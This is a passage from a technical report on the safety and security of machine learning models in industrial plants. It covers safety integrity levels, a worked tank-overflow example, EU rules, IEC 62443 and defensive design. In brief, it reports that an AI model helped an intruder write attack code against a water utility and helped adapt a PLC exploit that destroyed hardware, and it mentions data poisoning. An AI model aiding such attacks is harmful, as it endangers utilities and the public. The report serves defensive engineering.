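More recently, the British nuclear regulator and ten other organisations, including the Canadian regulator, issued a common document on licensing safety software (ONR, 2026). It covers how to demonstrate safety and sets software requirements according to the class of system. A learned model in a reactor's safety system would presumably have to meet the same requirements as other software, and Lundteigen's four properties would be a problem there too.

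### The case for keeping models out

Most process safety functions compare a measurement with a limit, which takes one line of logic. A model would add complexity to a task that the plant already performs well, and the plant would also have to protect the model's parameter file, training pipeline and training data. The TRITON malware, which targeted a plant's safety controllers, is a good reason to keep the number of components an attacker could target small.

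Engineers once raised similar objections to software. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, and many specialists doubted that programmable controllers could replace them. They considered software harder to understand and verify, and worried that faults could stay hidden for years. Industry then developed methods for safe software, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Programmable systems diagnosed faults better than relays and could handle far larger plants.

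The precedent of software suggests that a permanent ban would be a mistake, but it gives little support for using learned models in safety functions today. Software gained acceptance after engineers restricted how it could be written and built tools to check it. A program for a safety controller is still a set of rules that a person can read. Learned models don't yet have equivalent restrictions and checks.

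The case for excluding learned models from safety functions is weakest where no simple limit describes the hazard. A machine that must stop when a person comes too close has to recognise people in different postures and clothing, perhaps including someone in a wheelchair. Engineers can avoid the problem with a fence or a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses it, but these barriers aren't practical everywhere.

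### The case for diagnosis and extra shutdowns

A model can monitor the safety equipment for faults, such as a valve that moves more slowly than it used to. It can also trigger a shutdown alongside the conventional logic, so that either one can stop the process. If the model can't block the conventional logic, it can't prevent a shutdown that the logic would have triggered.

Suppose the conventional function fails on 0.005 of demands, and the model would stop the process in half of those cases. The combined failure probability is then 0.0025. But if the conventional function fails because its valve is stuck, a command from the model to the same valve doesn't help. The model adds protection only if it uses a different sensor or a different way to stop the process.

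The plant's operator doesn't have to prove the figure of one half unless the plant relies on it. If the conventional function meets the required SIL alone, any risk reduction from the model is extra. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that only adds risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical.

False shutdowns are the main drawback. A model that checks the process once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. Even with one false alarm per ten million decisions, it would stop the plant about three times a year. Each restart costs money and can be more dangerous than steady operation. An attacker could also trigger shutdowns. A plant can reduce this risk by having the model alert an operator first, but the delay makes the model less useful in a fast emergency.

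Diagnosis can turn into reliance without anyone deciding that it should. For a single valve with a constant rate λ of hidden failures and a full test every *T* hours, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

λ*T* / 2.

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. If a model reports that the valve is healthy and the plant therefore tests it only every three years, the probability rises to 0.013, which is enough on its own to lower the safety function to SIL 1. The function stays in SIL 2 only if the model finds the hidden failures, so the model has become part of the safety case. Plants should therefore keep the original test interval until ordinary valve tests provide evidence that the model's diagnoses are correct.

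### The case for a verified envelope

Some engineers would let a learned model act freely within limits that simpler, verified logic enforces. This is the runtime assurance described earlier for learned controllers, and it is attractive because nobody has to verify the model.

How much the limits reduce the model's usefulness depends on how tight they are. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for having a model. Limits that account for how the process changes over time give the model more freedom, but they are usually still conservative. They also need a reliable measurement of the process, and a learned estimate shared by the controller and the shutdown logic would undermine both.

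In this design, the verified limits are the safety function, and the model is only a controller inside them. The design is therefore a strong argument for learned control, but it doesn't show that a model can be the safety function. The limits also help little when the model's task is to recognise the danger, as with the person near the machine, because fixed logic can't check the model's answer without solving the same problem.

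Another option is to run several models and take a vote. If two models each miss 1% of demands independently, both will miss the same demand only 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of their misses have a shared cause, that rises to about 0.11%, or 11 times as often. Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes. The technical report recommends varying the training data, labels, sensors, hardware and development teams.

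For process plants, the best-supported uses of a learned model at present are extra shutdowns and diagnosis, provided that the conventional function meets its SIL without them. An envelope is the better choice for a learned controller. Where a hazard has no simple limit, a model may be the only automatic option, but tests alone could probably justify a claim of SIL 1 at most, and only if developers can show that the tests resemble real use.

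### EU rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include some safety components. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants aren't on that list, but a model in one can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU product law requires an independent body to assess, such as pressure equipment.

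An amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Once these rules apply, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks throughout its life, use sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must also resist poisoning and evasion where relevant. The plant that uses it will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For the listed infrastructure uses, the supplier can assess compliance itself, without an independent body.

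The Act's infrastructure category excludes components used only for cybersecurity. It would therefore normally exclude a network detector that only looks for intruders, but could include a model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Because plants rarely replace equipment, some models could remain exempt for a long time.

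The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, before either of the AI Act's dates. It explicitly treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. If such a component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before sale. Lawmakers negotiated over the overlap between the two laws in 2026, so manufacturers should check the amended text for which AI requirements apply to machinery.

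It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that developers train once and then freeze. The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but TR 5469 doesn't support using such a model in a safety function at all.

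## How do the consequences of the same error differ from zone to zone?

The same wrong number can cause a tank to overflow within an hour, stop production, or have no effect for weeks. The result depends on what receives the number and which protections don't rely on it.

This example uses an invented tank with a floor area of 10 m². An on-off controller opens the inlet when the level is below 3.5 m and shuts it above that. At 4.5 m, a trip in the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts a second valve on the inlet pipe. At 5.0 m, the tank overflows. With the inlet open, the level rises by 0.5 mm a second, a net inflow of 5 litres a second. A learned model estimates the level, and its estimate starts to be 1.6 m too low.

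### In the controller and the trip

The true level is 3.5 m, but the controller receives a reading of 1.9 m and opens the inlet. As with any biased soft sensor, feedback can't correct the error. The level reaches 4.5 m after about 33 minutes. If the trip has its own level switch, the trip shuts the second valve, and the plant loses production but spills no liquid.

At that moment the operators' screen shows 2.9 m, so the trip looks false. If an operator believes the screen and bypasses the trip, the tank overflows about 17 minutes later.

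If the trip also uses the learned estimate, it never activates. Even when the tank is full, the estimate is 3.4 m, which is below both the trip limit and the controller's target. The tank overflows 50 minutes after the error begins and then spills 18 m³ an hour until someone notices.

Smaller errors are less dramatic but can also remove the protection.

| Estimate reads low by | True level at which the controller shuts the inlet | Independent trip | Trip on the same estimate |
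|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 3.8 m | Not needed | Would act at 4.8 m |
| 0.8 m | 4.3 m | Not needed | Can't act before the tank overflows |
| 1.2 m | 4.7 m | Acts at 4.5 m | Doesn't act; the level stops at 4.7 m |
| 1.6 m | 5.1 m, above the rim | Acts at 4.5 m | Doesn't act; the tank overflows |

With an error of 0.8 m, the tank seems to run normally, but the shared trip no longer protects it. If the inlet valve then stuck open, the tank would overflow. A routine test that feeds a simulated reading of 4.6 m into the safety logic would still pass, because the logic works and only its usual input is wrong.

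Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault disables several barriers that were supposed to back each other up. A small overlap is enough to matter. Suppose the estimate goes badly wrong once a year and the independent trip fails on 0.5% of demands. The tank then overflows once in 200 years on average. If 2% of the estimate's errors also disable the trip, the chance of an overflow per error is

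0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025,

or once in 40 years. The overlap need not be a shared model. Two different models can fail together if they read the same pressure transmitter or run on the same server.

### On a screen, in a monitor and in an office

Now suppose a conventional transmitter feeds the controller, the trip has its own switch, and the learned estimate is used only to advise operators. The resulting advice is to raise the target by 1.6 m, to 5.1 m. The target changes only if an operator agrees, and the operator can see that the transmitter reads 3.5 m. If the operator does agree, the trip again occurs 33 minutes later.

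If operators accepted the bad target about 20% of the time, as Reichenbach's inexperienced participants did with a wrong diagnosis, and received one such recommendation a year, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years, compared with once in 200 for the controller. This assumes that the operator's mistake and the trip's failure are independent, which they wouldn't be if the operator also bypassed the trip.

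In a process monitor, the error does not change the tank level. Suppose the monitor warns operators when its estimate passes 4.0 m, and an intruder forges the transmitter's reading so that the controller keeps the inlet open. An accurate monitor would warn operators after about 17 minutes, leaving another 17 before the trip. With the estimate 1.6 m low, they get no warning, and the trip is the first sign of the attack. If the monitor instead compared its estimate with the transmitter's reading, the error would set off an alarm at once and keep setting it off, and operators might silence it before any attack began.

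A maintenance model could use the same level estimate to judge the condition of the pump at the tank's outlet. It subtracts the pressure due to the liquid in the tank from the pressure after the pump to find how much pressure the pump adds, measured as a height of liquid. If the level estimate is 1.6 m too low, the result is 1.6 m too high. Suppose a new pump adds 20 m and the crew overhauls it when that falls to 18 m. The calculated figure won't fall to 18 m until the true figure is 16.4 m, so the overhaul comes days or weeks late.

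An estimate that read too high would make a healthy pump look worn. In their generator example, CISA and its partners list only the risk of early replacement, but a late repair could cost more. A constant offset would not affect a maintenance model that used only how fast the level rises, because the offset cancels out.

Even an error on the business network can make the tank overflow. Suppose road tankers can also fill the tank through a separate connection, and purchasing software orders enough to restore the level to 3.5 m. If the software's figure for the tank's contents is 19 m³ when the tank actually holds 35 m³, it orders 16 m³, but the tank only has room for 15 m³. If nobody checks a gauge before unloading, about 1 m³ spills, less whatever the process uses in the meantime. The trip doesn't prevent this because it shuts a valve on a different pipe.

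| Zone | Model's role | Time to effect | Remaining barriers | Worst credible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (level 1), with an independent trip | Opens and shuts the inlet | 33 minutes to the trip | The trip; someone reading a gauge | Lost production, or an overflow if an operator bypasses the trip |
| Safety system sharing the controller's estimate | Decides whether to trip | 50 minutes to the overflow | Someone who looks at the tank | An overflow of 18 m³ an hour |
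| Advisory screen (level 2) | Recommends a target | 33 minutes to the trip after an operator agrees | The operator's check; the trip | The same as for the controller |
| Process monitor (level 2 or 3) | Warns of attacks | None until an attack happens | The trip; other alarms | An attack that runs unnoticed until the trip |
| Maintenance (level 3) | Forecasts repairs | Days or weeks | Routine inspection | A failed pump |
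| Purchasing (level 4) | Orders deliveries | Days, until the next delivery | A gauge check before unloading | A spill of about 1 m³ |

The time available to catch an error generally grows with distance from the physical process, but severity doesn't fall in the same order. An error in an office program can cause a spill, even though a faulty monitor closer to the process can't.

### How an error crosses from one zone to another

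In a real plant, one estimate may serve several of these purposes. If the historian stores it, the maintenance, purchasing and monitoring programs all receive the same wrong level on the same day. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, describe a similar "feature store" in large online businesses, which supplies the same prepared inputs to many models. They point out that an attack on a model's training data affects more than the computer that holds the file, because the model's later decisions change too. They say existing risk tools ignore this and treat the data like any other file.

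Shared data can also defeat a check that looks independent. An operator who doubts the model's advice might open a trend chart of the level, but the chart may show the same stored estimate. Retraining also prolongs the error's effects. A monitor retrained on several weeks of readings near 1.9 m would treat that level as normal and raise alarms when somebody corrected the estimate.

An error in a model can affect other equipment that runs copies of it. Suppose engineers install a supplier's faulty update on four identical tanks on the same morning. If the tanks have independent trips, they all stop filling within about half an hour of each other. But if the trips share the model's estimates, the tanks together spill 20 litres a second, and a site drain built for 8 litres a second can handle the spill from only one. Firewalls between the zones don't block the faulty file, because it arrives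 by the approved maintenance route.

Automatic target changes pass an error down to lower levels. If software at level 3 writes the new target of 5.1 m straight to the controller, the advisory case becomes the controller case, even though the controller and its transmitter are working correctly. If the software also speeds up the supply pump so that the net inflow doubles, the trip comes after 17 minutes instead of 33. Correcting the estimate later doesn't restore the old target, so someone has to reset the target too.

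CISA and its partners mention this danger briefly, as a higher risk of cascading failure when actions are more tightly coupled. *AI and Machine Learning in Automation*, a guest article for the industry security alliance ISAGCA, lists adjusting set points across many control loops as a benefit of machine learning. It also advises plants to isolate AI from critical control networks where possible. A plant can't fully do both with the same model, because an isolated model can't write set points. Even with a one-way gateway above level 2, bad readings could travel up and an engineer could carry a faulty model file down.

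### How IEC 62443 turns consequences into security levels

IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for industrial control system security. Its part on risk assessment, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires a target security level for every zone and conduit. It distinguishes a consequence, such as a spill, from its impact, such as a $100,000 fine and $25,000 in clean-up costs.

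ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) explains that assessors start with the worst case, setting the likelihood of a successful attack to one and giving no credit for safeguards. At this stage, the tank's controller gets the same rating whether or not the trip is independent, because the tank can overflow in both designs. Assessors count existing safeguards only in a later, more detailed assessment.

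ISAGCA's example sorts consequences into three severity categories. Category A includes a death, B a major injury, and C an injury that needs only first aid. A matrix combines severity with five degrees of likelihood, and each security level lowers the likelihood by one degree, or roughly a factor of ten. The table applies the matrix to the tank, assuming that the company tolerates risks up to "medium" and that the likelihood starts at the highest degree.

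| What an overflow could cause | Severity | Risk before protection | Target security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aid at most (clean water) | C | Medium-high | 1 |
| A major injury (a corrosive liquid) | B | High | 2 |
| A death (a toxic liquid) | A | High | 3 |

The tank, the model and the error are identical in all three rows. Only the liquid differs.

Companies are supposed to write their own scales, and they should check ISAGCA's before copying them. ISAGCA's matrix uses 5 for the highest likelihood, but the accompanying likelihood scale uses 1 for "certain" and 5 for "remote". Taken literally, the two together would rate an almost certain death as a medium-low risk. A three-day outage at one site also fits none of the severity categories.

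The term "security level" has no settled definition. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles* defines the levels by the attacker a zone should resist, from casual or accidental violations at level 1 to skilled, highly motivated attackers with extended resources at level 4. IEC's risk-assessment part defines a security level as a measure of confidence that a zone is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) criticised a draft of that part for treating the level as an amount of risk reduction when other parts of the standard defined it by type of attacker. The criticism also applies to ISAGCA's 2021 guidance, which still uses the risk-reduction definition.

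Some companies avoid the problem by defining levels by consequence. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* gives a scale on which level 3 means halted production or damaged equipment and level 4 means a risk of death. The toxic tank would be level 4 on that scale but level 3 in the table above, so a supplier who hears only "level 3" doesn't know what the plant needs. None of these scales measures the same thing as a safety integrity level.

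Assessors also disagree about how to treat likelihood. According to ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, some experts keep likelihood at one even in the detailed assessment and rank risks by consequence alone, because good incident records don't exist. Others make cautious estimates from the skill and access an attack would need. For attacks on learned models, the first approach seems safer at present because there is even less incident history to estimate from.

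### When the model and its effect are at different levels

A risk rating based on a computer's position in the network can badly underrate a machine learning model. Wen (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Industrial Control System with an Improved CVSS*, scored 30 attack scenarios on a model of a stirred chemical reactor. The method multiplies each score from CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, by a safety weight for the Purdue level of the attacked equipment, from 1 for field devices to 0.05 for the business network.

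The average severity was 4.65 at level 1, 4.36 at level 2 and 0.44 at level 4, but this ranking comes largely from the weights. Without them, the site management network and the business network both score 8.8, the highest of any scenario. The weights make sense for an ordinary office computer that can't affect the reactor, but they would be wrong for purchasing software that can overfill a tank or an office server that trains the model in a PLC.

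Under ISAGCA's 2021 guidance, an assessment must include any cloud service that performs a function of the control system. The same reasoning applies to a learned estimate that feeds the trip. IEC requires plants to keep safety-related equipment in separate zones, and where they can't, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. A model server that supplies the trip's only level reading is therefore part of the safety system for practical purposes, whichever room or network it is in.

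Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* judges a model's risk by whether it advises or acts, but the risk also depends on where the advice goes. The purchasing software in the example sends no commands to equipment, but its orders can still lead to a spill.

### What has happened in real plants

A general search found no public reports of a plant incident caused by a machine learning model failing or being attacked. This is weak evidence that such incidents haven't happened, because nobody appears to have systematically reviewed the record, which has known gaps.

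Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* argues that unintentional incidents can do as much harm as attacks and that an attack can look like an accident. Its example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while staff blamed faulty equipment for more than a year. Similarly, the invented tank's log would probably show a high-level trip, which a technician might blame on a bad level switch. It is also unclear how many plants run learned models, so even a complete record with no incidents wouldn't give a failure rate.

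Several recent reports could be mistaken for such incidents. In a laboratory test, researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to help adapt an exploit from one PLC model to another and accidentally destroyed hardware. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes the case in an AI-generated summary and reports that the work still needed significant human guidance. The test involved no working plant and no machine learning model inside a control system.

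A real intrusion at the municipal water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, also involved AI only as the attacker's tool. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the intruder and identified the gateway to the plant's control network as a valuable target. The intruder tried to guess the gateway's passwords and failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident because the intruder stole data from government IT systems. A count of "AI incidents" at utilities would therefore include it, although no machine learning model in the plant failed or was attacked.

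Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This is an opinion about the future rather than a report of an actual event.

Ordinary security incidents, by contrast, are common. *SEC595*, a course page from the security training company SANS, cites the company's 2025 survey, in which one in five industrial organisations had an incident that year. Nearly 40% of the incidents disrupted operations, so about 8% of all the organisations had disruptions if each affected organisation had only one incident. Almost a fifth of facilities took more than a month to recover fully.

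## How should a plant decide where a model may run and what must surround it?

A plant should use a learned model only where a simpler method would do worse, and put it as far from the equipment as its task allows. The protection the model needs depends on what it can change and what takes over when it fails. Official advice on these measures comes mostly from engineering judgement, because few researchers have tested them.

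### Five decisions, in order

A plant first has to decide whether it needs a model. CISA and its partners advise owners to check whether an established method meets the need before they consider AI, and to ask whether their staff could maintain an AI system. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote that guidance, summarises the point more strictly, saying that owners should add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

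The plant next decides whether the model will advise a person or control the process directly. Advice is the safer default when a person has time to check it. Direct control makes sense only if waiting for a person would lose most of the benefit.

The role then narrows the choice of zone. A model that only reads data can run outside the control network, but one that writes set points must run close to the controllers, or the plant has to open a connection into the control network from outside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) advises designing each zone to keep working without outside networks. Engineers can test this by unplugging the link to the model and checking whether the process continues safely.

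The fourth decision is what the model may write to. The zero-trust guide describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. An optimiser that adjusts one steam target might read 30 values but needs to write only one. Many older controllers can't enforce such permissions, so a gateway in front of them has to.

Finally, the plant has to choose what replaces the model. Manual operation may not last long enough. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. A fixed set point or a PID controller is often a better replacement, as long as it doesn't rely on the model's server. If no suitable replacement exists, the plant should give the model a smaller role.

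### Sending data out without letting connections in

CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the control network. A program inside the network copies readings to a staging server outside it, and the model reads them there. The firewall blocks any connection started from outside, so an intruder who takes over the model's server has no standing route to a PLC. A data diode, or unidirectional gateway, enforces the same rule in hardware.

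False readings can still pass out through a one-way link. An altered model file can still come in on a USB stick, so engineers should check the file's signature first. An operator can read the model's advice and enter the new set point. If the model has to write set points itself, it needs a separate, narrow, monitored route.

### What to record about each model

The inventory should list every model and everything that depends on it. For example, a soft sensor may feed a controller, an alarm and a daily report. If engineers withdraw the soft sensor and remember only the controller, the alarm may keep using the soft sensor's last value.

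CISA and its partners also want plants to log each model's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If an optimiser logs in through a shared operator account, investigators can't tell whether a person or the model changed a set point. The logs take little space, since recording 51 eight-byte values every second produces about 35 megabytes a day.

An intruder shouldn't be able to edit these logs. The zero-trust guide recommends sending records of privileged sessions out of the control network over a one-way link. In an alert on 30 November 2026, CISA repeated the advice to keep logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

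### When to switch back to conventional control

CISA and its partners tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but give no figures for control performance. Suppose a purity soft sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the laboratory checks it once a day. The plant could switch to conventional control after two successive errors above 0.3 points.

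If the errors are independent, a healthy soft sensor would trigger this rule about once in 500 days. A constant bias of 0.45 points would trigger it after 2.6 days on average, and a bias of 0.3 after six. If substandard product is expensive, six days may be too long, and more frequent laboratory samples would help more than a lower threshold. A person should approve the return to the model, because the plant could otherwise switch back and forth.

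### Staged tests and incident plans

CISA and its partners recommend testing in stages. Engineers start on simple test equipment, where trials are quick and mistakes do little harm. They move next to realistic systems that use real hardware but don't run the plant, and only then to the plant itself. Virtual controllers can speed up the early stages when the test doesn't need to reproduce physical effects.

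The guidance advises against exposing production data in test environments, but a model tested only on artificial data may fail on the plant's own readings. Testing on a copy of the plant's records, with access as strict as for the originals, would address both concerns. The guidance also says owners should update models continuously with new data, which could undo the protection that testing gave unless each version goes through the same tests.

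The incident plan should cover both attacks on the model and ordinary failures, and explain how to bypass or replace the model. The zero-trust guide recommends that plants name in advance who may disconnect a system, review the plan every quarter and test it at least once a year. Its backup list covers control logic, configurations and application data but does not mention models. Plants should also back up the model file, its scaling constants and the approved training data, or they may restore a controller without the model it depends on.

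### A generator that should give 30 days' warning

In the fictional example from CISA and its partners, an organisation wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and moving the data must not push bandwidth use above 80%. The costs and failure rates below are invented.

Suppose a site's generators break down four times a year, and each breakdown lasts 100 hours. A planned repair takes 20 hours, so each correct warning saves 80. The 25% target then means saving 100 of the 400 hours. A model that catches only half the failures saves 160 hours, so it would still meet the target, with 120 hours saved, if it also caused five needless inspections of eight hours each.

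The site could also meet the target by luck. If breakdowns are independent and average four a year, a site with no model would still have three or fewer in 43% of years. Engineers should instead count how many failures the model predicted at least 30 days ahead.

A conventional method might be the better choice here. If an hour of downtime costs $5,000, each correct warning is worth $400,000. Suppose a fixed vibration limit would catch 40% of the failures and the model 50%. The model would then catch 0.4 more failures a year, worth $160,000 before counting false warnings. If the model and its protection cost $200,000 a year more than the limit, the plant should keep the limit.

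The bandwidth threshold is ambiguous because it could cover all traffic or only the model's data. Twenty vibration sensors that each send 20,000 16-bit readings a second produce 6.4 megabits a second. That is 64% of a 10-megabit network's capacity, but another 4 megabits a second of control traffic would overload it. Sending ten 32-bit summary values per sensor each second would use a thousandth of the bandwidth of the raw readings. The example also calls for near-real-time processing, but if warnings come 30 days ahead, uploading data once a day would delay them by at most a day.

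The example requires protection for the collected data, including a log of changes, but doesn't address who can alter the maintenance records at their source. These records often sit in business software that many employees and contractors can edit. Someone who marks an old bearing as replaced can make the model predict years of further life. Deleting records of past failures could corrupt the next version of the model, a form of the poisoning described earlier. A change log shows who made an entry but doesn't confirm that the work was done. Comparing recorded replacements with the parts taken from the storeroom would be a partial check.

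The example names only one risk, replacing a part too early. If that wastes $25,000 of the part's remaining life and a breakdown costs $500,000 in lost output, one false "healthy" reading that leads to a breakdown costs as much as 20 early replacements. Parsons advises crews to verify the data before they schedule a repair, which helps against false warnings. But a "healthy" reading doesn't prompt a repair, so nobody would make that check.

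As with safety valves, the main protection is to keep routine inspections even when the model rates a generator as healthy. This makes the 15% cut in maintenance costs harder to reach, because cutting inspections is an obvious way to save money.

A sensible design for this generator runs the model outside the control network, lets it write only draft work orders, and returns to scheduled maintenance and fixed vibration limits if the model fails.

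### What to demand of vendors

A plant may acquire a model without choosing one. CISA and its partners warn that some OT devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection to work. Buyers should ask for these terms in the contract:

- **Disclosure.** The vendor lists every embedded model, what it does and where it runs. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, helps, but the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. A minimal list may therefore say nothing about training data.
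- **On-site operation.** The product works without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.
- **Control over data.** The contract says where plant data goes and whether the vendor may train on it. Readings that the plant keeps only briefly can survive in a model trained on them, so a deletion clause should cover such models too.
- **An off switch.** The operator, not the vendor, decides when to disable the AI feature.
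- **Warnings.** The vendor reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take a wrong action.

Engineers should try turning the machine learning feature off during acceptance tests, with the internet connection cut as well. A device may let them turn the feature off but then hold its last output or stop working. Small utilities may have little power to negotiate, which is one argument for standard contract terms across an industry.

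### What the 2026 guidance changes

The official documents of 2026 add detail to the December 2025 advice but don't replace it. Apart from the EU duties described earlier, most of this guidance remains voluntary. The zero-trust guide has no section on AI. Its main contributions here are permissions for individual data points, logs that are sent only outward, and a formal review of every change, with a full backup before and after the change.

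Companies that rent out language models charge for and limit use by tokens, which are small pieces of text. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* explains that an attacker can use up an organisation's quota and lock out its staff. In the guidance, released in October, CISA and four allied agencies advise critical-infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready. A plant that rents a model should therefore plan for a provider that refuses requests as well as one that is offline.

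NIST's work is less settled. In January, NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning in OT. Its September announcement of the draft revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists changes such as network monitoring and zero trust but doesn't mention AI. A separate profile for critical infrastructure was still being planned in April. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says the profile will address fail-safe operation and resistance to attacks. One example is a plant monitor that checks for conditions outside those in which engineers verified it. This check would be a useful trigger for fallback because it doesn't have to wait for wrong outputs.

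### Which measures have experimental support

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Independent measurements and physical invariants | Experiments on SWaT and similar data; an attacker who forges all the related readings can still pass |
| Tests on a simulated plant | Experiments with generated PLC code, which found unsafe programs that had compiled |
| A test for every retrained model | One supplier's records, in which 22% of retrained models failed |
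| A simpler controller that takes over | A mathematical guarantee that holds only if the measurements are true |
| Human approval | Experiments, which found that people often accept wrong advice |
| One-way data flow | Engineering reasoning; a working diode physically blocks inbound traffic |
| Inventories, separate identities, incident plans and vendor terms | Engineering judgement |

The December 2025 guidance cites no trials of its measures, and no published study appears to compare plants that use them with plants that don't. This lack of evidence matters little for an inventory of models, since engineers can't switch off a model they don't know about. It matters more for human approval and fallback thresholds, which can seem well designed and still fail in use.

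### Objections about cost, staffing and lost benefit

Parsons writes that AI isn't an immediate priority for most industrial control environments, and that plants should complete basic security controls and build a trained team first. Recent attacks support his view. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment was needlessly online, had default passwords or none, and wasn't separated from other networks.

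The protective measures are also expensive. CISA and its co-authors acknowledge that inventory tools for every part of a network, and separate environments for testing software updates, may cost too much. A small utility could start with a spreadsheet of its models and the vendor's test results, but those results won't cover the utility's own process. If it can't afford to test a model on that process, it should use the model only for advice that staff can check.

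However, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that protections should be in place before infrastructure depends on AI, because later changes could be prohibitively expensive and fewer people may be left to intervene. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with the long life of plant equipment.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* calls for more AI-based defence in OT because, it argues, attackers with AI now move faster than traditional defences. According to MeriTalk, CISA says that AI tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques used or the weaknesses targeted. Fixing those weaknesses therefore still helps, and a passive detector can speed up detection without being able to block a control command.

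Strict limits on learned control would also give up savings, such as the steam saved at Yokkaichi. CISA and its partners ask owners to limit such control rather than ban it. But a plant without Yokkaichi's slow process and safeguards has a much weaker case for using it.
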